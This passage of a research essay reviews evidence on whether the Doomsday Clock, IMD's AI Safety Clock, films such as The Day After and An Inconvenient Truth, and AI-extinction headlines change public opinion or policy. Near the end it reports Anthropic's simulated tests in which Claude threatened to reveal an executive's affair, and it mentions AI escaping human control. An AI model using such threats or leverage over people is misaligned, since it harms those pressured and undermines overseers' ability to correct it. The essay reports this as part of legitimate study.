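The history of protest suggests that setting the Clock close to midnight is not enough to mobilise people. In June 1982, when the Clock stood at four minutes to midnight, about a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the nuclear arms race. The Clock has stood at three minutes or less since 2015, and no protest against nuclear weapons in that time has been nearly as large. The early 1980s differed in many other ways, including new missiles in Europe and several films about nuclear war, so the comparison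 cannot show that the Clock has no effect. Wellerstein judges that the Clock has never produced public outcry or radical change.

An effect on policy is even harder to find, because the board often moves the Clock in response to policy. Between 1984 and 1991, the board moved the Clock back from three minutes to midnight to 17, in response to events such as the two major arms treaties the superpowers signed in that time. In its own history, the Bulletin credits Western European opposition to American missiles with inspiring the treaty of 1987, and does not claim that the Clock led people to protest.

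Even if the board never reacted to treaties, we would expect some improvement after its worst settings. If international tension rises and falls at random, the board will set the Clock closest to midnight when tension is unusually high, and tension will then usually fall whether or not the Clock has any influence. A supporter who points to the years after 1984 would therefore also have to explain why the improvement was greater than expected by chance.

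More recently, Daniel Holz, the physicist who chairs the Bulletin's expert board, said that the major powers had become more aggressive after the 2025 warning instead of heeding it (Rogers, 2026, *Doomsday Clock 2026*). In January 2026 the board drew attention to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired on schedule nine days later. Nine days is very little time to rescue a treaty, so this is only weak evidence against the Clock. Nobody knows how leaders would have behaved without any of these warnings.

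The former UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon called the Doomsday Clock a global benchmark for existential risk when the Bulletin received a peace prize in Seoul in September 2026. His praise suggests that some people close to power know and respect the Clock, but he did not name a decision that it had changed.

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment testing whether the Clock changes people's behaviour, or any event study comparing what people did just before and just after an announcement. A small study could easily have escaped notice. We have reasonable grounds for thinking that the Clock attracts attention, but without such studies we have almost no measurement of whether it increases concern, prompts action or changes policy.

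### Clock settings and death rates

In March 2025 the Bulletin published a study of the Clock and public health by Samuel Sinclair and David Silbersweig. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where they work, they found that mortality from Alzheimer's disease, suicide, accidental injuries, and alcohol and drug use was higher when the Clock was set closer to midnight. Sinclair called the study a first step with limitations. Discover Magazine's *The Doomsday Clock’s Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being* went further and suggested that "existential stress" may play a role in mental and physical health.

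The main difficulty is that the Clock has moved towards midnight for most of the past thirty-five years, so it will be correlated with anything that rose steadily during that time. Across the 14 different settings chosen from 1991 to 2026, the correlation between the minutes remaining and the calendar year is −0.94, where −1 would be a perfectly straight decline. Alzheimer's deaths could therefore follow the Clock closely just because populations grew older. American deaths from drug overdoses also rose over much of the same period, largely because of prescription painkillers and then illegal opioids.

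Death rates from cancer and HIV in the United States have fallen since the 1990s, while the Doomsday Clock has moved closer to midnight. The Clock did not cause that decline, so a correlation with its setting is not enough to show influence.

A war or an economic crisis could also affect both the board's decision and people's health. Death records do not show whether the people who died had ever heard of the Clock. At most, such a study could suggest that people's health suffers when the world becomes more dangerous. To find out whether the announcement itself has an effect, researchers would have to remove the long-term trend and look for a change in the weeks after each move. Even then, a rise in deaths would not show that the Clock achieves the Bulletin's aim of getting people to press their governments.

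### Objections to the design

Some critics think the Clock would work poorly even if everyone paid attention to it. The journalist Michael Lemonick complained in 2016 that it "doesn't actually gauge anything measurable", and that nuclear war and climate change have completely different timescales. A nuclear war could begin today, whereas the worst effects of climate change will build up over decades. Lifehacker Australia's *How the Doomsday Clock Works* (2018) dates the inclusion of climate change to 2007, so two minutes to midnight in 2018 did not mean the same as it did in 1953. Because the Clock combines several dangers into one reading, a fall in one can also hide a rise in another.

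Simon Beard, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, instead treats the Clock as a measure of how well leaders are responding to the dangers they face. On this reading, the present setting can be later than any in the Cold War even if the world is no more dangerous, because today's dangers need more cooperation than countries are providing. This makes it easier to put different hazards on one dial, since leaders can fall short on all of them at once. But most people would not take "85 seconds to midnight" to mean this. If the Clock measures the gap between what leaders do and what they should do, it could move towards midnight in a year when the chance of catastrophe fell.

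The board also has little room left to move the Clock forward. It took ten seconds off in 2023, one in 2025 and four in 2026. If it took off four every year from now on, the Clock would reach midnight in 2048. The board could avoid this by making ever smaller moves, but few people will care about half a second. In 2025 it asked people to treat even a one-second move as a sign of extreme danger, which gives them no way to tell a small change from a large one. Daniel Zimmer, who researches existential risk at Stanford, thinks that counting in seconds instead of minutes may help. The board also has plenty of room to move the Clock back. It did so by seven minutes in one step in 1991, and a move that large would be news again.

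Others worry that people get used to the alarm. DT Next's *Mobilising fear* argues that the Clock is no longer useful, because constant talk of catastrophe may dull people's sense of risk or give politicians an excuse to govern through fear. Zimmer accepts that people may become numb, but says this would be their fault, not the Clock's. That is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't make a warning that people ignore any more useful. Kelvey suggests that people must have heard a warning to grow tired of it, and that those who are aware but fatalistic may be easier to move than those who know nothing.

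Evidence from hurricanes is mixed. Company managers stopped reacting after several nearby hurricanes, but the false alarm over Hurricane Bertha barely changed how people in South Carolina responded to the next storm, which had its own forecast. A new setting of the Clock gives people less information than a storm forecast, because the time has been within two minutes of midnight for years and no event has shown whether the board was right.

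Moving the hands back to make the next warning more striking would be dishonest if the board thinks the danger is as great as ever. But the board could do more to tell people what to do, since fear appeals tend to work better when they include a remedy. The full statement recommends several measures, but someone who sees only a headline learns only the time. In a debate about the Clock that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) published, one participant recommended that scientists hold a dialogue with the public and take non-experts' concerns seriously. Scientists might then learn which actions people think are worth taking, but a dialogue would reach far fewer people than a headline.

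Some critics accuse the board of political bias. The Bulletin denies this in a pledge, reproduced by the artist Sam Heydt, that calls it non-partisan and admits to one prejudice, that it is "opposed to extinction". The pledge is weak evidence, and the 2026 paper on technology attacks the Trump administration in strong language, such as "ignorance-driven, meat-ax budget cuts". The Clock's record is better evidence. It moved towards midnight under the Democratic presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, and was furthest from midnight under George H. W. Bush, a Republican. So the board does not simply reward one American party, though it could still favour arms control and international agreements more than conservatives would.

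Even an unbiased board may find it hard to persuade sceptics. In Colo and Pommey's model of scientific warnings, listeners discount what an expert says if the expert would gain by exaggerating. The board uses the Clock both to describe the danger and to make people act on it, so a sceptic can suspect that it chose a time close to midnight for effect. A move away from midnight is easier to believe, because it makes the call to action less urgent.

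### The AI Safety Clock

IMD, a business school in Switzerland, launched a similar clock for AI in September 2024. It covers what IMD calls uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, meaning highly capable AI that acts without human oversight and could cause serious harm. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* sets out three things that its researchers follow:

- how well AI systems reason and solve problems,
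- how far they can work without people,
- how much they can do in the physical world, including through robots, weapons and infrastructure.

The researchers also track laws and AI companies' safety policies, and say that effective regulation could slow the clock or turn it back.

IMD sets the time by combining its own research and expert opinion with a dashboard that collects information from more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. The dashboard is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how IMD converts a new model or law into minutes. The method still depends on judgement, as the Bulletin's does, although it sounds more systematic. News coverage can show that companies are releasing more models without showing how much more dangerous the world has become. IMD says it does not claim to predict uncontrolled AI.

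IMD's AI Safety Clock started at 29 minutes to midnight. In September 2025, IMD moved it forward four minutes, its largest single jump, to 20 minutes (IMD, 2025). IMD moved it to 18 minutes in March 2026, citing the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and the growing military use of AI (IMD, 2026). It still read 18 minutes in early September, with no sign of a change since.

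IMD's clock covers only one technology, so it avoids the problem of combining climate change with nuclear war. But its 18 minutes and the Bulletin's 85 seconds are not comparable, because the Bulletin's midnight is the catastrophe itself, while IMD's is the point at which uncontrolled AI could become dangerous to humanity. IMD's clock also moved 11 minutes closer to midnight in its first 18 months, and at that rate it would run out of minutes about two and a half years after March 2026.

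IMD wants its clock to raise awareness rather than alarm, and presents it to the mainstream media to influence policy. As with the Doomsday Clock, there seems to be no published test of whether it does.

### An experiment on the Clock

The Doomsday Clock's effect would not be especially difficult to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups. The first would read a short article about the Clock's latest setting and the board's reasons for it. The second would read an article of the same length that gave the same facts from the same experts but didn't mention a clock. The third would read about something unrelated. Any difference between the effects of the first two articles would then be due to the symbol.

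The researchers would ask about worry straight away, but the main results should come four weeks later. They would invite everyone back, ask them to name the most important problem facing their country, and offer them a chance to send their representative a real message about nuclear weapons or AI. The researchers would count the messages sent and treat people who did not come back as not having acted. Otherwise, the Clock could appear to work only because it had put off the people who did not already care.

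The experiment would have to be large, because few people write to their representatives. Suppose that 3% of those who read the plain facts would do so, and that the Clock would raise this to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group would need about

7.84 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.01² ≈ 5,300 people.

That makes about 16,000 people in all, roughly a quarter as many as took part in the 63-country experiment on climate change. It would also be better to avoid January, when people in every group might see the Clock on the news.

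Even if the Clock led to no more messages than the plain facts did, it could still be valuable for getting those facts into the news. Researchers could study this separately by counting stories about nuclear weapons, climate change and AI in the weeks around each announcement. They could compare years when the announcement competed with other big stories to years when it did not, as Eisensee and Strömberg did with disasters. If coverage of these dangers rose only in years without competing stories, that would be good evidence that the Clock had caused the increase.

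## Have films about catastrophe changed opinion or policy?

Researchers have studied several catastrophe films much more closely than the Doomsday Clock. A film might affect policy by changing the minds of many viewers, who then vote or campaign differently, or by impressing a single leader with the power to act. The evidence on mass audiences comes from surveys and, in one case, sales records. For leaders, we have to rely on diaries, official papers and the recollections of aides.

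### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war devastates Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties and hoped for recruits, while supporters of nuclear deterrence warned of public hysteria. Counsellors prepared telephone lines for distressed viewers but received few calls.

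*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes random nationwide telephone surveys on the evening ABC broadcast *The Day After*, both before and after the film. The film did not transform people's views on armaments or nuclear war. The researchers also found no sign of a new movement in messages to Congress, the White House, ABC and antinuclear groups. The one surprising change was a rise in support for President Reagan, although the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, had boasted that ABC was spending millions to call Reagan a liar. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, appeared on ABC straight after the film to say that American policy was designed to prevent such a war, and some people may have been responding to him as much as to the film.

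Support for a freeze also had little room to grow. By 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans already favoured one. About as many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to it, and the film gave them no reason to trust the Soviets more.

Other measures did change. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports surveys of households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient to people, and they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. But they also felt less able to help prevent a war, thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to.

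Witte's model of frightening messages predicts that people who feel threatened and powerless will become defensive, yet these people said they were more willing to act. Diamond and Bachman's study of American high-school students, described in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023), may help to explain this. It distinguished nuclear concern, meaning frequent worry about war, from nuclear despair, the belief that annihilation is likely and humanity will not survive. The two were uncorrelated. Concerned students took more interest in politics, and despairing students took less. A film could therefore increase both concern and despair, perhaps in different people. Schofield and Pavelchak's results are also about what people intended to do, and the messages that Crossen and colleagues examined suggest that few people became campaigners afterwards.

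Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the changes in people who had not watched the film, and attributed this to the controversy around it. If they are right, comparing viewers with non-viewers would miss part of the film's effect. But the news could also have changed people's views. Three days after the broadcast, for example, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe.

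The film attracted attention, and The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality* credits it with an enormous impact on the national conversation. But people could talk about nuclear war a great deal without coming to think it more likely. Surveys that Powell examined show that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film appeared.

### A new ice age at the cinema

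In *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film released in May 2004, global warming shuts down an Atlantic Ocean current and suddenly causes an ice age. According to *The Long Melt* (2015), the film received more than ten times as much news coverage as the UN climate panel's 2001 report.

The best-known study of the film *The Day After Tomorrow* is Anthony Leiserowitz's article *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*. He surveyed Americans a week before the film's release and again about four weeks later, with extra interviews of people who had seen it. In a later account, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more worried, more supportive of climate policy and more likely to say they would change their own behaviour. These differences remained after he allowed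 for demographic and political factors.

People who already worried about the climate may still have been more likely to buy a ticket. Big Think points out that people tend to choose films they already agree with, as the religious audience for *The Passion of the Christ* did. Controlling for politics removes only part of this problem, because voters for the same party can differ greatly in how much they care about the climate.

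Even if the film caused the whole difference of 11 percentage points, only about 10% of Americans saw it. Across the country, that would raise the share of people who were concerned by

0.10 × 11 = 1.1 percentage points.

Each survey would need roughly 24,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting so small a change from a starting point of about 75%, so an ordinary opinion poll would miss it. *The Day After* reached about four times as large a share of the population in one evening.

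*The Day After Tomorrow* spread some of its errors. Viewers were more likely than non-viewers to think that global warming could cause a new ice age, which climate scientists consider very unlikely. *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe et al., 2006), a British study, found that filmgoers became more concerned about climate change but thought extreme events less likely to result from it. The drama may have led some of them to treat real risks as part of the fiction.

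According to *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Americans expressed a high level of concern about global warming but were less actively worried about it, which helps explain why they ranked it low among national problems.

Website visits give some evidence of how people acted on their interest. Hart and Leiserowitz tracked six sites about global warming and found increased traffic from ten days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Two scientific institutes put up pages about the film only when it opened, so they missed at least the first week of extra interest. The increase does not show whether visitors were worried about the climate or just wanted to know whether the film was accurate.

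### Buying carbon offsets after *An Inconvenient Truth*

*An Inconvenient Truth*, former vice-president Al Gore's documentary about climate change, opened across the United States in June 2006. In *The Al Gore Effect*, Jacobsen (2011) tested whether the film led people to buy carbon offsets, which are payments for projects meant to reduce emissions, such as wind farms or new forests. Offsets suited the test because people buy them mainly out of concern for the climate. Only about 2% of people near a cinema that showed the film saw it there, so a change in local electricity use, for example, would have been too small to detect.

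Carbonfund, a non-profit seller of carbon offsets, gave Jacobsen records of 12,902 purchases between March 2006 and March 2008. The film's distributor listed the 1,389 postal districts where cinemas had shown it. Jacobsen compared purchases in districts within ten miles of a listed district with purchases in districts farther away, before, during and after the film's main run in June and July. Carbonfund did not advertise locally, so its advertising could not explain a difference between the two groups.

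This method is called difference-in-differences. In the simplest version, Jacobsen estimated

ln(yᵢₜ) = α + γ₁Cᵢ + γ₂(Cᵢ × Fₜ) + ωₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here yᵢₜ is the number of offsets per person in area i in month t. Cᵢ is 1 for the area near the cinemas and 0 for the area farther away, and Fₜ is 1 in June and July 2006. The term ωₜ captures anything that affected the whole country in a given month, such as Christmas, and εᵢₜ is random variation. The film's effect is γ₂, the extra change in offsets per person near the cinemas while the film was showing.

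Suppose sales rose from 100 to 120 far from the cinemas and from 400 to 720 nearby. Without the film, we would expect nearby sales to rise by the same 20%, to 480. The actual 720 is 50% higher than that, so the film's estimated effect is a 50% increase in nearby sales.

Jacobsen's actual result was also about 50%, with different statistical models giving increases of 45%, 50% and 63% in the number of offsets. The 45% estimate is imprecise, and its test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from below 10% to above 80%. The increase appeared larger within five miles of a cinema than five to ten miles away, as expected if people had to travel to see the film, but he could not measure the difference precisely.

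Cinemas were more likely to show the film in liberal areas, and the districts near those cinemas were richer and better educated than the comparison districts. But sales in the two groups of districts followed similar patterns before the release and several months afterwards. Any other cause would have had to raise sales near those cinemas just as the film arrived and stop as it left. Jacobsen found no evidence that the effect was weaker in more conservative areas.

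The comparison could also understate the film's influence. If newspaper articles about it led people everywhere to buy offsets, sales would have risen in both groups, and Jacobsen would not have counted that increase. The same problem arises with *The Day After*, because people who had not seen the film seemed to respond to the controversy.

The effect did not last. There was weak evidence of a smaller increase in August and September, and by October it was close to zero. Sales did not then fall below their usual level, so people had apparently bought extra offsets rather than buying early. Most of the offsets covered one year, so anyone who wanted to continue would have needed to buy another in June or July 2007, but there was no sign of a second increase then.

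Carbonfund emailed customers often but did not remind them when a year had passed. American homeowners who bought insurance after a flood received a renewal notice every year, and the increase in policies lasted much longer. A reminder might have kept more of Gore's audience paying, but Jacobsen could not test this.

The 50% rise also started from a very low base. In June and July 2006, Carbonfund sold 544 offsets near the cinemas. Jacobsen attributed 182 of these to the film, worth about $16,150 and equivalent to 2,900 tons of carbon dioxide. Assuming that every other seller had the same increase, he estimated that the film led to 7,280 extra purchases nationally, worth $646,000. That is roughly one purchase for every 500 of the 3.7 million or so people who saw it in American cinemas. They spent $24 million on tickets, about 37 times the cost of the extra offsets. The extra offsets were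 equivalent to the yearly emissions of 5,500 of the more than 100 million American households.

The film could have had a larger effect on the climate by changing what voters wanted. A Pew survey found that the share of Americans who thought human activity was warming the earth rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006. Jacobsen thinks the film may have caused some of this increase, though there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. Later polls described by Big Think suggest that overall opinion had changed very little since the film's release. People who were already concerned had become more concerned, while many others still disregarded the problem.

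### Films that presidents watched

A film that barely affects most viewers could still matter if it affects a president. But many presidents watch a lot of films. The Reagans are said to have watched more than 300 at Camp David, the presidential retreat, and some of these were bound to come before a decision on a similar subject. Evidence that a film mattered would have to show that it led the president to act differently or sooner.

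| Film | When the president saw it | Later decision | Earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | Reagan, June 1983 | September 1984: directive on computer security | 1977: directive on protecting government communications; 1981: Pentagon computer-security centre |
| *The Day After* | Reagan, October 1983 | January 1984: conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union | 1981: offer to cancel new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own; 1982: talks on long-range weapons |
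| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* | Biden, one weekend in 2023 | October 2023: executive order on AI | October 2022: proposed principles for AI; May 2023: meeting with heads of AI companies |

### Reagan and *The Day After*

Reagan saw *The Day After* about six weeks before the public did. He wrote in his diary, quoted by Mental Floss, that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". He added that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. The diary is good evidence that the film upset him, but strengthening the deterrent was already his policy.

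Some historians think the film helped to change Reagan's course. In *The Day After*, Craig (2023) argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. The political scientist Beth Fischer made a similar case in 1997. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire, but in January 1984 he called for dialogue and spoke of the interests that ordinary Soviet and American people shared.

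Overpeck found no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan continued to send new missiles to Europe and ordered faster research on his planned missile defence, which he thought was the best hope of preventing a war. Two days before the broadcast, he wrote in his diary that the film was antinuclear propaganda and that the administration would use it to argue for what it was already doing. Two days after the broadcast, he said the film had told people nothing they did not already know.

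The film was one of several frightening experiences for Reagan that autumn. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. In November Soviet commanders may have suspected that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a real attack. That month Reagan also attended a briefing on American plans for nuclear war, and he later wrote that it resembled the film in several ways. The film may have helped him imagine the war described in the briefing, but it's hard to separate their effects. The 1984 election also gave Reagan a reason to sound less warlike.

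Minutes or speech drafts that mentioned the film would be much better evidence, especially if they showed that Reagan had rejected a harsher version of the January speech because of it. Meyer later said that Reagan never sent him the telegram that people sometimes cite, which supposedly credited the film with a part in the 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan reported in 2016 that President Reagan watched it on 4 June 1983 and described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and said the problem was much worse than the president thought. Further reviews followed, and in September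 1984 Reagan signed a directive to protect government computers and communications.

This account is more persuasive than the one about *The Day After* because it includes each step from the film to the directive. Reagan asked a specific question, an official investigated it, and a decision on the same subject followed. Another journalist, Lou Cannon, had also reported that Reagan told members of Congress about the film.

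Specialists had been working on the problem for years, however. The computer scientist Willis Ware warned about it in 1967, and the film's writers asked him whether their plot was realistic. That summer, the FBI also identified a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The specialists' work and the break-ins could have prompted a directive even if Reagan had never seen the film.

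The film probably moved computer security up Reagan's agenda, and officials were able to respond probably because specialists had already studied the problem. Finding an order dated June 1983 that began an unplanned review would make the case for the film's influence much stronger, while finding a plan for the same directive from before June would weaken it.

The directive's effect on computer security is less clear. It gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, a large role in protecting civilian government computers. Congress objected and passed a law in 1987 that gave much of that role to a civilian agency.

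### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023, the day President Biden signed his executive order on AI, the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI that escapes human control and sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

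Reed's remark implies only that the film may have added to Biden's concern. He also said Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard AI imitate people's voices. These demonstrated real technology and were closer than the film to many of the problems the order covered.

The timing also makes it unlikely that the film started the work on the order. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July, and nine days later the White House said it was already developing an executive order. Biden could still have asked for stricter rules after seeing the film. The order required companies to report on the training and safety testing of the most powerful models, and drafts from before and after his visit to Camp David could show whether he had strengthened that part. Without those drafts, the story is weak evidence that the film changed the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

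### Films since 2025

Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025) follows American officials who have less than twenty minutes to respond to a nuclear missile heading for Chicago. Netflix reported about 22 million views in the film's first three days on the service. It calculates views by dividing total hours watched by the film's length, so the number of people who watched may be different. Those views were spread over many countries and three days, whereas 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* on one night.

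Officials mostly disputed the film's accuracy. In the film, missile interceptors work only about 60% of the time. The Pentagon replied that its interceptors had been 100% accurate in tests for more than a decade, according to New Lines Magazine's *Nuclear War Movies Are Back*. Both figures have some basis, since earlier tests included many failures. The dispute drew attention to missile defence, but there is no sign that it changed policy.

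There seems to be no published before-and-after survey of the film's viewers. New Lines Magazine observed little public outcry when Trump announced new nuclear tests that autumn. Some viewers were frustrated that the film ends before the president decides how to respond.

*Why A House of Dynamite is a Wake-Up Call for Gen Z*, from NTI, which campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers, praises the film for not offering easy answers such as voting or signing a petition. This may make the film more honest, but frightening messages tend to work better when they tell people what they can do. NTI also hopes the film will reach young people who avoid political news, since most of them use streaming services. Streaming plausibly makes a film easier to find, but viewers still have to choose one about nuclear war over everything else on offer.

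*The AI Doc* (2026) is a documentary about the benefits and dangers of AI. It includes interviews with people who fear that AI will destroy humanity and people who are building it. In *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise*, Siskind and Gormely (2026) urged congressional staff to watch the film. They work at a think tank, so their recommendation is not an official reaction. It also does not show that staff watched the film or changed a bill because of it.

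No one seems to have published a measurement of how *The AI Doc* affected opinion or behaviour, but researchers could adapt Jacobsen's method. They could compare places near the cinemas that showed the film with places farther away, using the number of messages to Congress about AI or donations to groups that work on it. They would need to track these for at least a year to find out whether people stayed involved.

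### Expert judgements and slower effects

In July 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an issue on films about doomsday. In *Introduction*, its editor, Drollette (2026), says that nuclear experts kept mentioning *Threads*, a 1984 British film that follows the survivors of a nuclear war over several generations. In one of the essays, the political scientist Dan Drezner praises the film for criticising emergency plans that would be useless in a real war. In another, the geneticist turned film scholar David Kirby argues that *Gattaca*, a 1997 film about a society that judges people by their genes, was accurate in many respects.

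A film can give experts a clear example to argue about without changing what the public thinks. Experts' admiration for a film is a good reason to take its ideas seriously, but it is little evidence of how many other viewers understood those ideas or acted on them.

Attempts to suppress a film may increase its audience. In the early 1980s the American Justice Department labelled *If You Love This Planet*, a short film of a speech by the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, as foreign propaganda. The decision attracted heavy press coverage, and the film won an Oscar. Its director, Terre Nash, thanked the department for promoting the film when she accepted the award. Nobody can say how many people would have watched it without the controversy.

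Caldicott's career suggests that films may also have effects too slow for most studies to detect. She says that books and films inspired her to become a campaigner, including *On the Beach* (1959), in which fallout from a nuclear war kills the last survivors in Australia. According to Overpeck, Edward Hume later used one of her books as a source for *The Day After* (1983). If she remembers her reasons correctly, *On the Beach* may have contributed to *The Day After* by influencing one unusually determined viewer. A survey of average opinion a few weeks after *On the Beach* came out would have missed this effect. However, many other people saw the film and never became campaigners.

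## Do warnings of AI catastrophe change what people think and do?

Researchers have tested warnings about AI that are much shorter than a film, by showing people headlines, articles and a public talk, and by asking them to choose between campaign messages. Most of these studies recorded opinions within about an hour, so they are better evidence about what people think than about what they do.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

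A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a British House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

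The complaint could be about individuals or institutions. A reader who starts to worry about extinction might care less about biased software, or a regulator that sets up a team on extinction might have fewer staff to deal with bias.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

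Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
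| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

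Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would reach the usual 5% significance level by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms were also increases, although only one was statistically significant after the adjustment. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

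The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in June, when the result implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.4. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large distraction effect, but they do not rule out a small reduction in how much people think present harms matter.

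Some readers have taken the result further. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary posted on the website LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

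The experiments also looked for distraction in separate ratings of each danger, where it was least likely to appear, because participants could worry more about one danger without worrying less about another. Attention and priority are more limited, as the evidence on the "finite pool of worry" suggested.

Even after reading about extinction, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two, if they happened, about the same, which is odd if they were thinking of everyone dying. The rating scale stopped at ten, which may be too low to show the difference, or people may respond as weakly to the size of this loss as they do to the number of birds drowned.

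### Distraction in institutions

The claim about institutions is harder to test. One version is that talk of existential risk makes AI seem more powerful, which attracts investment and draws attention away from real harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out what must be true for this claim to hold. The talk must have caused the investment, but the paper suggests that ChatGPT may have caused both the talk and the investment, since it impressed investors and made people worry about where AI was heading. More investment must also lead people to neglect present harms, but it might instead create more harms for them to notice.

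The paper gives more weight to another version of the argument. If warnings about extinction give technology executives a larger role in policy debates, and the executives use it to argue that companies should regulate themselves, efforts to address present harms could well suffer. But this would still require evidence that the warnings gave the executives that role, since they might have had it anyway as heads of very large companies.

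Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers this argument alongside Hoes and Gilardi's result and concludes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions. To answer them, researchers could look at grants, staff and committee hearings. If spending on present harms fell in organisations that took up existential risk, but not in similar ones that didn't, that would be evidence of distraction that an online survey can't provide.

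### Readers of a "Doomsday" packet

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people much more to read than five headlines. Between January and May 2026, they recruited 100 Americans without training in computer science and gave them a packet they called "Doomsday". It contained excerpts from an academic overview of catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an account by Anthropic of simulated tests in which its AI system Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. One excerpt compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons and warned that the clock was ticking. The researchers excluded three people who did poorly on a reading test, which left 97.

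The researchers compared each person's answers before and after reading. People became more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, and less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37. A Bayes factor here is how many times more probable the data are if views changed than if they did not.

The study was inconclusive on whether the packet changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI, although much of the packet was about that risk. With only 97 readers, the study could have missed a modest change. Many readers may also have already agreed that advanced AI could be hard to turn off. The data favoured no change, by about seven to one, in readers' views on whether AI would replace human workers, so readers did not just give more alarming answers to every question.

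The drop in confidence in safety testing is less certain than the Bayes factor suggests. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the packet, always in the same order, and the later questions may have drawn lower ratings regardless of what people read. The question about AI's effect on society was worded the same both times, so that result is more certain. Another 718 people answered the same questions as the "Doomsday" readers but read neutral texts about AI. Comparing the two groups would have accounted for the change in questions, but Hou and colleagues relied on the change among the "Doomsday" readers alone.

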